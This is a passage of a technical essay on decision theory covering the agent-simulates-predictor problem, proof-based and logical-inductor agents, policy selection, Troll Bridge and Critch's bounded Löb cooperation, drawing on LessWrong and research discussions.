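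Even the weaker condition fails if the predictor fills the box every round until the agent first two-boxes, then leaves it empty for ever. An agent that knows this should one-box if γM > K, the same threshold as for the predictor that expects a repeat. But a learner that doesn't know which of the two predictors it faces can find out only by two-boxing once. It then loses one prize if the predictor expects a repeat, but all later prizes if the box stays empty, in which case the best average it can still get is $1,000. For environments of this kind, Ryabko and Hutter can guarantee only the worst-case value, which is the average that remains attainable after any history. Here that is also $1,000, which the agent could have had by two-boxing from the start.

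Caution doesn't solve the problem in general, because another predictor might punish the first one-boxing instead. To be protected, an agent needs a prior that gives enough probability to the trap it actually faces. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has found the box full so far, and believes that either the box is always full or it will stay empty forever once the agent two-boxes. Two-boxing gains the agent $10,000 in discounted terms if the box is always full, and loses it $8,990,000 otherwise. The agent therefore keeps one-boxing if it gives the second possibility a probability above about one in 900, and that probability never changes because the agent never two-boxes.

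## Agent simulates predictor: how extra computing power can hurt

A one-off Newcomb's problem has no past choices for a predictor to learn from, so a predictor too weak to simulate the agent has to reason about it in general terms. Gary Drescher proposed a problem of this kind, agent simulates predictor (ASP), which Vladimir Slepnev posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2011. The agent in ASP earns $1,000, while a weaker agent with the same decision theory would have earned $1,000,000.

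### Drescher's problem

The boxes and prizes are the usual ones. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and roughly how much computing power it has. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and can run the predictor's whole program before it chooses. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out which prediction it makes.
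2. The agent now gives that prediction probability 1. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whichever action the agent conditions on, so the agent no longer regards the contents of the opaque box as depending on its choice.
3. If the prediction is one-boxing, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If the prediction is two-boxing, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. The agent takes both boxes either way.
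4. Steps 1 to 3 use only two facts about the agent, its decision theory and its ability to run the predictor. The predictor knows both, so it can go through the same steps, conclude that the agent will two-box and leave the opaque box empty.
5. The agent runs the predictor, finds that it predicted two-boxing, takes both boxes and collects $1,000.

The agent runs the predictor but the predictor never runs the agent, so there is no infinite regress. The predictor can be right only by predicting two-boxing, because if it predicted one-boxing, the agent would discover this and take both boxes.

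A weaker agent that also follows UDT but can't finish running the predictor stays uncertain about the prediction. Suppose it thinks the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about agents like itself, whichever way they choose. It then expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, and fills the box. The two agents' reasoning differs at step 2, where the weaker agent's probability that the box is full is 0.99 if it one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes. The stronger agent's probability is 0 or 1 whatever it does, so it two-boxes for the extra $1,000.

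UDT is supposed to avoid this kind of trap by setting aside what the agent has observed. In the version with transparent boxes, for example, a UDT agent that sees the million still leaves the $1,000 behind. But standard versions of UDT don't set aside the results of the agent's own calculations, so an agent that calculates that the million is there acts on that result.

The extra computing power hurts the agent only because the predictor takes it into account. If someone upgraded the weaker agent after the predictor had filled the box, the agent could run the predictor, find the box full and leave with $1,001,000. An agent that could simulate the predictor but predictably ignored the result would also find the box full, and most proposed solutions start from this observation.

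### One agent, two search limits

Proofs make it possible to state all this exactly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that chooses by searching for them. Let A() be the agent's choice, 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and let U() be its payoff. Both are outputs of programs whose text the agent has. The agent starts with the highest possible payoff and works down, searching each time for a proof of a statement of the form

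if A() = a, then U() = u.

As soon as it finds one, it takes action a.

A statement of this form is true whenever its first half is false, which is why the agent in the earlier example took $5 instead of $10. Soares and Fallenstein show that, for the same reason, this kind of search can recommend an option that a program provably never picks. The agent is safer when the program is its own, because if it finds a proof about action a, it takes a, which makes the first half of the statement true. So if its axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, the agent always receives the payoff named in the proof it acts on.

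Suppose the predictor uses the same axioms as the agent. It searches all proofs of up to N symbols for a proof that A() = 1, and fills the box only if it finds one. One way to prove a program's output is to write a complete record of its run, if the record fits within N symbols. Let N be 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, which is huge but easy to write down, and compare two agents.

The small agent searches proofs of up to a billion symbols. A record of its run fits easily within N symbols, so if the agent one-boxes, the predictor will find the record and fill the box. The agent can prove this without producing the record, by arguing generally that it would fit. I assume only that this argument takes less than a billion symbols. The agent first looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000. It can't find one, because it would then two-box and receive that sum, which would mean that the predictor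 had proved a falsehood. It goes on to $1,000,000, finds a proof that one-boxing pays that amount, and takes the one box, which is full.

The large agent's limit is high enough to fit a record of the predictor's entire search, so the agent can prove whether the box is full. If the box were full, the agent would prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, which is the first payoff it looks for, and would take both boxes. But the predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will one-box, and sound axioms can't prove a false statement. So the box must be empty. The agent can't act on a proof that it will receive $1,000,000, since it would not receive it, and the best it can prove is that two-boxing pays $1,000.

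The two cases differ only in the agent's search limit. Raising it lets the agent prove what is in the box, but also makes the agent's run too long for the predictor to record. A short proof might in principle still settle the large agent's choice, but the predictor would have to prove that the agent's enormous search for $1,001,000 finds nothing, because the agent finishes that search before it considers $1,000,000. For limits in between, neither side can record the other's run, and the result depends on whether either has a shorter argument about the other.

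### Longer searches against stronger axioms

An agent can also search longer than its predictor but have weaker axioms. Slepnev devised a model in which each side is stronger in one way, and a companion model reverses the roles. The two axiom systems are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger partly because it proves that PA is sound, which PA can't prove about itself.

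Both models rest on a lemma. Let A be a program that outputs 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that A stops within some stated number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that

A() = 1 if and only if PA proves "A() = 1".

The right-to-left direction is the soundness of PA, which ZFC proves for all cases at once. From left to right, if A outputs 1, it does so after finitely many steps, and PA can prove this by going through them one at a time. The PA proof may be gigantic, and it grows faster than the run itself, since each line may have to write out everything in the program's memory. But the ZFC proof only has to show that the PA proof exists, without writing it out.

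| Agent | Predictor | Opaque box | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs up to a limit | PA, all proofs | Full | One-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| PA, all proofs | ZFC, proofs up to a limit | Empty | Two-boxes | $1,000 |

The agent here uses ZFC and a limited proof search. The predictor searches through PA proofs until it finds one that the agent one-boxes or one that the agent two-boxes. It fills the box in the first case and leaves it empty in the second. The agent's program always stops, so PA has a proof of whatever the agent does, and because PA is sound it has no proof of the opposite. The predictor is therefore always right, and by the lemma ZFC has a short proof of this. If the agent's search limit is large enough to reach that proof, the agent can prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000.

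Before it gets that far, the agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000. One-boxing never pays that much, and two-boxing pays it only if the predictor is wrong. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof, because acting on it would have to yield a payoff that the agent can't receive. Two-boxing can't pay exactly $1,000,000 either, so the first proof the agent finds is the one about one-boxing, and it takes one box. This choice can be verified in PA, so the box is full. This agent can't work out the prediction by running the predictor, because the proof that the predictor needs is too long for the agent's search. It can only prove that the prediction will match its choice, which is enough for it to choose one-boxing.

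Now reverse the roles. The agent searches all proofs in PA, and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a limit. If the predictor finds no proof about the agent either way, it leaves the box empty. The predictor's program always stops, so the lemma applies to it, and PA can prove what the prediction is. ZFC can reason about both possibilities:

- If the prediction is one-boxing, PA proves that the box is full, and so that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. It doesn't prove that one-boxing pays this, because the agent would act on the proof and PA would have proved something false. The agent two-boxes.
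- If the prediction is two-boxing, PA proves that the box is empty. No proof can lead the agent to a payoff above $1,000, again because PA is sound, and PA does prove that two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent two-boxes.

The whole argument is short, so the predictor finds it within its limit. It concludes that the agent will two-box and leaves the box empty. The agent then confirms that the box is empty and takes $1,000.

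These steps are Drescher's, with every "the agent will conclude" replaced by a proof. The predictor doesn't follow the agent's search, which is infinite. It needs only the general fact that PA doesn't prove falsehoods, which it can't prove without the stronger axioms. A predictor with the same limit and only PA's axioms might fail to prove anything about the agent, but its default rule would still make it leave the box empty.

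An agent can't really search all proofs. To move on from $1,001,000 to the next payoff, it must know that none of infinitely many proofs will work, which takes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether a given program ever stops. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives both the agent and the predictor oracles. One side has ZFC and a halting oracle. The other has a second-level oracle, which tells whether programs that can consult a halting oracle ever stop. Its axioms are PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property", where a finite calculation can check the property for any one number. ZFC proves these axioms sound as well, so a version of the lemma holds and the results don't change. An agent with ZFC one-boxes and finds the box full, while an agent with the second-level oracle two-boxes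 and finds the opaque box empty. The agent's loss therefore doesn't come from the predictor running out of time, since the predictor has an oracle too.

### Should the agent trust the predictor?

One objection to these models is that two-boxing may be the right choice in them. The agent reasons in PA, so it can't prove that the predictor's theory, ZFC, is consistent. For all the agent can prove, ZFC is contradictory and the predictor can prove anything, including that a two-boxer will one-box. Without grounds for thinking the predictor is accurate, the agent has no reason to give up $1,000.

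The person who raised this objection also saw a problem with it. PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing but doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000. If the agent simply couldn't tell what one-boxing would lead to, we would expect PA to prove neither. If PA could prove that the agent won't one-box, it would prove both, since anything follows from a false assumption. So the agent has reached a definite verdict against one-boxing by checking the predictor's calculation, rather than suspending judgment about an unreliable predictor.

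I think the reply is right, and the case of the large agent supports it. That argument relies on the axioms on both sides being sound, but not on whether the agent can prove this. Even if we gave the agent an extra axiom that the predictor's axioms are sound, the box would still be empty. Doubt about the predictor might justify two-boxing, but it isn't why the agent misses out on the million.

Another objection, from the discussion of Slepnev's post and related threads, is that the predictor in ASP is no better than a rock with "two-boxing" written on it. Its output is a constant that the agent can calculate, so it doesn't depend on the agent's decision. If the agent loses, that is because whoever stated the problem chose that rock instead of one with "one-boxing" on it. A richer agent that meets the other rock is facing a different problem.

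The reply is that the predictor reaches its output by reasoning from the fact that the agent follows UDT and will run the predictor, and a different fact would have led it to a different output. In one sense the output doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and UDT uses that sense when it works out what each action would lead to. But whether that is the right sense to use is what is in dispute, so UDT's own verdict can't settle it. The predictor also differs from a rock, which would give the same answer about every agent, because it fills the box for an agent that can't run it and leaves it empty for one that can.

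### Is the problem fair?

No agent can do well in every possible problem, because for any decision theory one can describe a world in which a beam of protons destroys any machine that runs it. Failing in such a world is no evidence against the theory, so decision theorists would like to set aside unfair problems like this one and judge theories on the rest. The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, gives another example, a problem that punishes every agent except those that pick the alphabetically first option.

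Two-boxers have made the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes one kind of agent rich. The usual defence is that the prediction depends only on what the agent chooses, not on how it decides. An agent that one-boxes after long thought and an agent that one-boxes out of habit both get the million.

Chris Leong pointed out in January 2019, in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, that this defence doesn't work for ASP. The predictor can predict the agent only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so the payoff depends on the algorithm as well as the choice. Suppose two agents both one-box. The first decides by a short general argument that the predictor can follow, and gets $1,000,000. The second runs the predictor, then does a long calculation that happens to end in one-boxing. The predictor can't follow this and leaves the box empty, so the second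 agent gets nothing. A slow agent lost money for the same reason in the earlier example of a predictor that was accurate only about quick decisions.

ASP still differs from the alphabetical problem, where an agent has to care about spelling instead of money to win. ASP doesn't reward a particular decision theory by name. An agent can win by reaching its decision in a way that the predictor can follow, which makes sense for an agent that wants money. The predictor's limits are also an ordinary fact about the world, and most things that predict us have them.

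The replies to Leong disagreed about what to conclude. One commenter called a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and thought that ASP does because it is a simplified version of a difficulty in bargaining. He saw no reason to exclude ASP from the class of fair problems as long as some decision theory might handle it without doing worse elsewhere. Leong's intuition was that doing well on such problems means doing badly on others. The commenter answered that an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces, then use either a theory that is good at ASP or one that is good at everything else. But the agent would have to recognise ASP before running the predictor, and the predictor would have to be able to follow that recognition step.

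Another participant had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games, programs that consult a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. He found them basically equivalent. ASP doesn't translate into any of them because it needs ordinary programs with limited resources, and he hadn't managed to define a class of fair problems for those. He agreed with Leong that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit, but regarded the question as open.

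A third suggestion was to consider a long series of ASP problems in which the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices. The predictions will eventually reflect any regular pattern in those choices, whatever the agent's source code. So only the policy matters in the long run, and the problem looks fair after all. Like Kosoy's treatment of predictors that learn from real rounds, this changes the problem, because Drescher's agent plays only once.

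I think "unfair" is a reasonable description if it means that the payoff depends on more than the choice, but it is a poor excuse for two-boxing. An agent's designer decides how it calculates as well as what it chooses. If one way of calculating predictably earns a thousand times more than another, that is a reason to prefer it, and it would be strange if a theory of good decisions could not take that into account.

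### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that illustrates the bargaining difficulty behind ASP. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. For example, if the players write 4 and 3, they receive $4 and $3, but if they both write 6, they get nothing.

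A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. She knows little about UDT except that it is very good at predicting people. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. So she writes 9. The agent simulates her, sees that she writes 9, and writes 1.

The human gets nine times as much as the agent, although she can't predict it in any detail. She correctly believes that it will work out her number and give the best reply. If she writes n, the best reply is 10 − n, so she can get any number up to 9. If she writes 10, the agent gets nothing no matter what it writes, so it has no reason to let her have the money. Two players with equal computing power would presumably settle on $5 each.

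Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage. Both players write their numbers at the same time, but the agent works out the human's number before choosing its own and treats it as already settled, just as the agent in ASP treats the prediction as settled. This puts her in the position of the leader in a Stackelberg game without any contract or promise.

They find it unsatisfactory that being better at predicting can harm an agent. Leong answered that this is just what happens when you deal with other agents, and that in some games being too rational gives the other players a reason to gang up on you. Even if so, this doesn't show that the agent has to accept $1. The rules allow it to write 5 whatever it finds. If the human knew that it would, her best number would also be 5.

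Resolving to write 5 helps the agent only if she knows it will. If the agent writes 5 and she has written 9, both get nothing. Suppose she thinks the agent will give the best reply to her number with probability p and will otherwise write 5. Writing 9 earns her $9p on average and writing 5 earns her $5 for certain, so she writes 9 if p is above 5/9. To get more than $1, the agent therefore has to be the kind of agent that a person who can't simulate it would expect to write 5.

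Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 post. The commenter who defended ASP as a fair problem couldn't find the game in that post and believed he was the first to raise it as a difficulty for UDT. He also thought Drescher had arrived at ASP by simplifying the game, much as Newcomb's problem simplifies the prisoner's dilemma. Slepnev's list of open problems from the same period includes both ASP and the game, the latter under the name "the stupid winner paradox". Thirteen years later, a participant who revisited the list judged both still open.

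## How a stronger agent can stay predictable to a weaker predictor

In most proposed solutions to ASP, the agent chooses early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, and keeps to that choice whatever it calculates afterwards.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 1,000,000 steps and the predictor has 1,000. If the agent decides at its last step, the predictor can follow only the first 1,000 steps and never reaches the decision. But if the agent fixes its choice at step 100 and never revisits it, the predictor can copy those 100 steps, even if copying each one takes ten steps. If the choice is to one-box, the predictor fills the opaque box. The agent still has 999,900 steps left, enough to run the predictor's whole program and find that the box is full, but it takes only that box and leaves the $1,000 it knows is in the other.

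The predictor also has to know that the choice at step 100 is final. If the agent's program could change the choice at step 900,000, copying the first 100 steps isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. If no later instruction could change the choice, the predictor can check this by reading the program instead of running it to the end.

The hard part is that the agent needs a good reason to one-box after only 100 steps of thinking.

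### Keeping the prediction out of reach

The proof-searching agents described earlier take both boxes because they prove what the predictor has done. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, proposed that an agent should temporarily prevent itself from finding such proofs. His method uses a diagonal step, in which a program checks whether anything has predicted its behaviour and, if so, does the opposite of what was predicted.

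Nesov first applies this to the agent's reasoning about itself. An agent that proves it won't take an action can be misled about what that action would pay, like the agent that took $5 instead of $10. Nesov's agent therefore checks the first M steps of its own proof search. If it finds a proof about which action it will take, it acts contrary to the proof. Sound axioms can't prove something that the agent then makes false, so no such proof turns up in those M steps.

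M also has to be large enough to rule out misleading proofs. Suppose the agent has a correct proof of at most L symbols that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. A misleading proof of the same length that one-boxing pays nothing would contradict it, so the two could be combined into a proof, only slightly longer than 2L symbols, that the agent doesn't one-box. If M is at least that large, the agent would find this proof and respond by one-boxing, which would make the proof's conclusion false. Sound axioms can't prove a false statement, so the misleading proof doesn't exist. A commenter pointed out that raising M changes the agent's program and might make the proofs longer. Nesov replied that L must be an upper bound that still holds after the change.

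In Nesov's treatment of ASP, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes and predicts two-boxing if it finds none. Any prediction of one-boxing is therefore correct. The agent applies the diagonal step to the prediction, taking both boxes if it proves within M steps that the prediction is one-boxing. By the same reasoning as before, it won't find such a proof in that time. But it may still be able to prove the conditional claim that if it one-boxes, the prediction was one-boxing. It can then take one box on that basis.

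Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, objected that if the predictor expects one-boxing, a record of its run proves this, so an agent that searches long enough will find the proof. Nesov answered that the agent decides before its search reaches the proof. With the budgets above, M might be 100, while the record would have to cover up to 1,000 steps. The agent's short run might also allow the predictor to prove something about it.

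Nesov left open the problem of proving that both sides one-box. Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are predictors. Nesov suggested that it could treat all sorts of facts this way, as long as it could still prove what follows from each of its possible actions. In his view, an event that an agent can predict only once it assumes its own choice is a good candidate for one that the agent controls.

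According to a comment on the post *Predictable Exploration*, a proof-searching agent may have no suitable moment for its early decision. Suppose the agent reasons in PA, and the predictor uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. An agent that simply stops early does well, because it can prove, without trusting the predictor's axioms, that one-boxing at once leaves a short proof for the predictor to find. But it gives up its extra computing power in every problem, including those where more thought would help.

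To stop early only when this pays, the agent would have to prove two things at the same point in its search:

- It is still early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does.
- The predictor won't reach a false conclusion within its budget, so the agent can't get both prizes.

The commenter thinks it is very unlikely that any proof length allows both. The second claim is about axioms stronger than the agent's own, and by the time the agent has checked it, the predictor probably can no longer follow.

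### An agent that trusts itself too much

Another proposal for ASP has the agent assign a probability to the predictor's axioms being consistent, instead of proving that they are, and decide early enough for the predictor to follow. In discussion, its author conceded that the agent may still take both boxes.

Suppose the predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will one-box. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so a predictor that uses them fills the box whatever the agent does. Now suppose the agent is almost certain that it will one-box. If it did two-box, it could think of only two explanations, that it had made a mistake or that the predictor's axioms were inconsistent. Suppose it gives a mistake a probability of one in ten billion and inconsistent axioms a probability of one in a million. Two-boxing would then be strong evidence that the box is full, so its expected payoff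 would be about $1,000,900. One-boxing can't pay more than $1,000,000, so the agent two-boxes, and its confidence that it would one-box was wrong.

With these prizes, the agent avoids this argument only if it thinks a mistake is at least about a thousandth as likely as inconsistent axioms. The author concluded that the method works only for agents that don't trust themselves too much, and that this would be terrible for multi-step plans, where an agent has to rely on its own later choices.

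The author also discussed a version of the problem in which the agent must output a simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes. The agent could split its output in two, choosing the boxes early and leaving the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to reason about. It would need some rule of thumb for finding such splits. The author had no good answer for a version in which the simulation serves as a key.

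### Letting an early state choose the policy

Logical inductors avoid some of these difficulties. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns steadily improving probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs output. It works like a market where simple programs trade bets on statements and the prices are the probabilities. By definition, no trader that runs fast enough can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

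An inductor that runs long enough learns to trust stronger axioms than its own. The agent and the predictor therefore differ only in how long they run, whereas in the proof-based models they could also differ in their axioms. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, builds an agent from two states of the same inductor. With a budget of n, the agent chooses as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage f(n), such as log n.
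2. It uses the early prices to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks one at random instead.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n.
4. It gives the later prices to the chosen policy, which returns an action.

The policy could be "one-box whatever the later prices are" or "take the action that the later prices favour". In most problems the second makes better use of the agent's computing power, but in ASP it leads to two-boxing. Suppose the agent chooses its policy at stage f(n) = 100 and the predictor runs the inductor to stage g(n) = 1,000. The predictor can then repeat the first two steps and learn which policy the agent chose. The prices at stage 100 don't yet show what the predictor will do, but they can reflect that the box is full for agents whose policy is to one-box. The agent therefore picks that policy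 and finds the box full.

If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 0.95, the best policy is to one-box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If it fills the box in proportion to that probability, always one-boxing is best.

The early state may be too small to handle n itself. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, every n from 524,288 to 1,048,575 has the early stage 19. The agent therefore estimates how well each policy does over this whole group of problems, and leaves the policy to account for the actual n later.

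The list of policies also has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, many estimates would be poor, and the agent would tend to pick policies whose payoffs it had overestimated. If the list grows slowly, a trader has time to find the top-ranked policies and bet that they are overvalued, and its profits push the estimates down.

Policy selection also handles the counterfactual mugging problem. Suppose a predictor calculates a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid in the other case. An early state that can't yet calculate the digit assigns an expected value of $4,950 to the policy of paying, so the agent pays even after a later state calculates that the digit is even. If the digit were easy enough to calculate by stage f(n), the agent would refuse.

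### Experiments that the predictor can foresee

The inductor still has to learn what each policy earns, and experiments can mislead it. The agent that found an empty box every day drew the wrong lesson from its exploration because the predictor didn't foresee it. *Predictable Exploration* suggests exploring in ways the predictor can foresee, so that the agent learns what happens when others expect it to take an action.

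If the agent can foresee its own experiments just as easily, it knows which action it is about to take, and its estimates for the other actions become unreliable. The solution is to make the experiment unpredictable to an early state but predictable to anyone who runs for longer. Let E be the sentence "the prices at stage 100 give E a probability below 0.01", and suppose the agent explores whenever E is true. The prices at stage 100 can't settle E, because a price below 0.01 makes E true and any other price makes it false. The price therefore stays close to 0.01, and E is true about 1 per cent of the time. A predictor with 1,000 steps can calculate the prices at stage 100 and check whether E is true, so when the agent explores by one-boxing, the predictor fills the box.

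Exploring single actions isn't enough in games. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates encourages the other player to defect, so the agent would learn to defect. The post suggests exploring policies instead, such as cooperating with a probability slightly higher than the estimated probability that the other player cooperates. If the other player foresees this policy, it has a reason to cooperate, and the agent learns that the policy works well. Demski's agent explores policies this way.

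Even this kind of exploration can go wrong, as in the Troll Bridge problem, where a troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as an experiment. The agent gets a reward of 5 for staying away, 10 for crossing safely, and 0 if the bridge blows up. An agent that starts out believing that the bridge is dangerous crosses only as an experiment, and each explosion seems to confirm its belief.

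Demski sketches a proof that his agent ends up avoiding the bridge even if it starts with accurate beliefs. The proof applies Löb's theorem to the claim that crossing yields 0. By this theorem, if a theory proves "if this claim is provable, it is true", it also proves the claim itself.

1. Suppose the early state has proved that crossing pays 0.
2. The agent's best policy is then not to cross, so if it crosses, it must be exploring.
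3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay 0.
4. So if the claim is provable, it is true. The agent can follow this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves the claim.

If f grows more slowly, the early state still finds this proof, only later. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's money favoured crossing. Demski expected that such a trader would lose its money as soon as the inductor began to prove that crossing is bad, but agreed that someone should check the proof more thoroughly.

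### Combining early ignorance with late knowledge

Demski's agent uses its early state only to choose a policy. The agent in Nisan's *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* instead chooses its action at the last stage, and uses an early stage k only to estimate the payoffs of the less likely actions. In ASP, the stage-k estimate for two-boxing is about $1,000, because it is based on experiments that the predictor can foresee. The agent therefore one-boxes.

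This breaks down when the agent has useful information that stage k lacks. Suppose the predictor puts in $1,000,000 times the probability it gives to one-boxing, and the agent gets an extra $1,000,000 if it two-boxes and a sentence X is true. The predictor gives X a probability of one half, but the agent runs slightly longer and knows whether X is true.

The agent should two-box when X is true and one-box when it is false. The predictor then gives one-boxing a probability of one half and puts in $500,000. The agent gets $1,501,000 when X is true and $500,000 when it is false, or $1,000,500 on average. That is $500 more than it would get by always one-boxing.

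But when X is false, the agent finds two-boxing more attractive. It knows that one-boxing will pay $500,000. Stage k doesn't know whether X is true, so it estimates that two-boxing will pay $1,000 plus half of the extra million, or $501,000.

Nisan's solution is to have stage k estimate the payoff separately for each case, and then weight the cases by what the agent now knows. When X is false, the estimate for two-boxing falls to $1,000, and the agent one-boxes. When X is true, stage k's estimate for one-boxing is $1,000,000, which is less than the $1,501,000 from two-boxing. In general the agent uses

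E(U | a) = Σ E_k(U | a, explore, Y = y) · P_n(Y = y | explore),

where U is the payoff, a is the action, and the sum runs over the values y of a variable Y. In this example, Y is simply X. In other problems, the facts the agent learns may be correlated with its action when it explores, so Y has to carry as much information as possible about those facts without carrying any about the action. This resembles the aim of differential privacy, which is to publish useful statistics without revealing facts about individuals.

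Nisan stated a theorem that, for a broad class of such problems, some agent of this kind eventually does at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action. In the proof sketch, k is smaller than the weakest predictor's budget, and the market includes a rich trader who bets that the agent will take the best constant action. The agent then takes that action, so the bet is correct.

The post now opens with a notice that it has major flaws. Nisan explained in a comment that the theorem and the examples require Y to keep as much information about X as possible without conditioning on the action, whereas the post conditions on it. The results also depend heavily on the choice of X, and making X rich enough isn't sufficient. Even if the theorem held, someone would have to supply the right k and Y for each problem. The agent also doesn't choose a policy, so Nisan could only hope that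 it could be made to handle counterfactual mugging.

### Why no cutoff suits every predictor

Policy selection needs a stage late enough that the prices are sensible, but early enough that the agent doesn't yet know the prediction. Suppose the prices are too erratic to use before stage 50. Against a predictor with 1,000 steps, the agent could choose its policy at any stage from 50 to somewhat below 1,000. Against a predictor with 200 steps, stage 100 works, but stage 500 doesn't, because by then the agent could have run the predictor and would choose to two-box. Against a predictor with 30 steps, no stage works, because the prices are erratic before stage 50, and by then the agent may already know the prediction.

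For any one predictor whose budget grows without limit, we can choose a function f that grows slowly enough to eventually stay below that budget. No single f that grows without limit works for all such predictors, because a predictor's budget could be log f(n), which also grows without limit but stays below f(n). A slow f also makes the agent wait longer for sensible prices. If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, the early state reaches stage 50 only when the agent's total budget is 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion steps. An agent with a budget of a million steps would choose its policy at stage 19.

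In some problems, the agent has the harmful knowledge from the start. Demski describes an agent whose creator runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Under policy selection, it plants them if it chooses its policy from an early state in which it doesn't yet know that it exists. But if its starting axioms describe the agent itself, or include its sense data, it can infer that it exists even in a very early state, and then has no reason to plant them.

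Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for problems like ASP at the start and decide as soon as it finds one. Demski replied that the inductor's first prices aren't good enough for the agent to recognise such problems or work out what to do about them.

About seven years later, Richard Ngo proposed adding a stage, so that a very early state decides how to use the early state, which decides how to use the final one. Martín Soto answered that each extra stage protects the agent better against knowledge it shouldn't act on, but also gives more power to an earlier and sillier state. He considers the problem unsolvable in general, because to choose a state that has taken in enough information but not too much, the agent would already have to know which information to ignore. Unless it happens to start with the right prior, it has to work this out by thinking, and so takes in the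 information.

Demski thinks an AI that sets aside too much knowledge could hand control to entities that people don't think of as existing, while one that sets aside too little could miss chances to cooperate. He would prefer a method that respects human intuitions about what to ignore, and Soto agrees that the right choice depends on the problems the agent will face. Soto's argument rules out a cutoff that works for every problem, but an agent that expects mostly predictors with budgets of a thousand steps or more could still do well with a cutoff of 100 steps.

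### Proofs that are shorter than the run

A predictor that can prove how the agent's run will end doesn't have to copy the run. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that this can work even when each side's choice depends on the other's.

He considers a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBot, with a proof budget k, searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

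When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to run out. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked either expected this or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In fact both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the claim that FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy. Because of how FairBot works, it is easy to prove for every k that

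if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true.

Löb's theorem applies to statements of this kind, but the ordinary theorem doesn't limit the length of the resulting proof, and FairBot needs a proof that fits its budget. Critch therefore proves a bounded version. Suppose a theory proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

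With an efficient proof system, any f that grows faster than log k is enough, because a single general proof covers every k and applying it to a particular budget takes little more than writing the number down. A budget of a million takes 20 binary digits to write, and a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ takes 333. The theorem that makes mutual cooperation provable here also makes it provable that crossing the bridge gains Demski's agent nothing, so that agent doesn't cross.

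The two budgets don't have to be equal. Critch calls an agent fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other side will cooperate. He lets each agent search longer when the other's program is longer. If this allowance grows fast enough, any two fair agents cooperate once both budgets exceed some threshold, however much the budgets differ. The weaker side therefore needs enough budget to find a proof about the stronger side's program, but not enough to trace that program's execution. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size.

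This kind of cooperation is also more robust than an earlier approach, in which a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself and so defects against a copy with one extra comment in its code.

The theorem doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it can be applied to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will one-box, and the agent one-boxes if it proves that the box is full. If both budgets are large enough, the box is full and the agent one-boxes. But the agent in ASP takes both boxes if it proves that the box is full. The theorem shows that a weak predictor can recognise a fair agent, but it doesn't show that an agent already choosing between the boxes has a reason to act fairly. The person who chooses the agent's program does have a reason to choose a fair one. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a program that defects against a FairBot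 gets 1, and one that provably cooperates gets 2.

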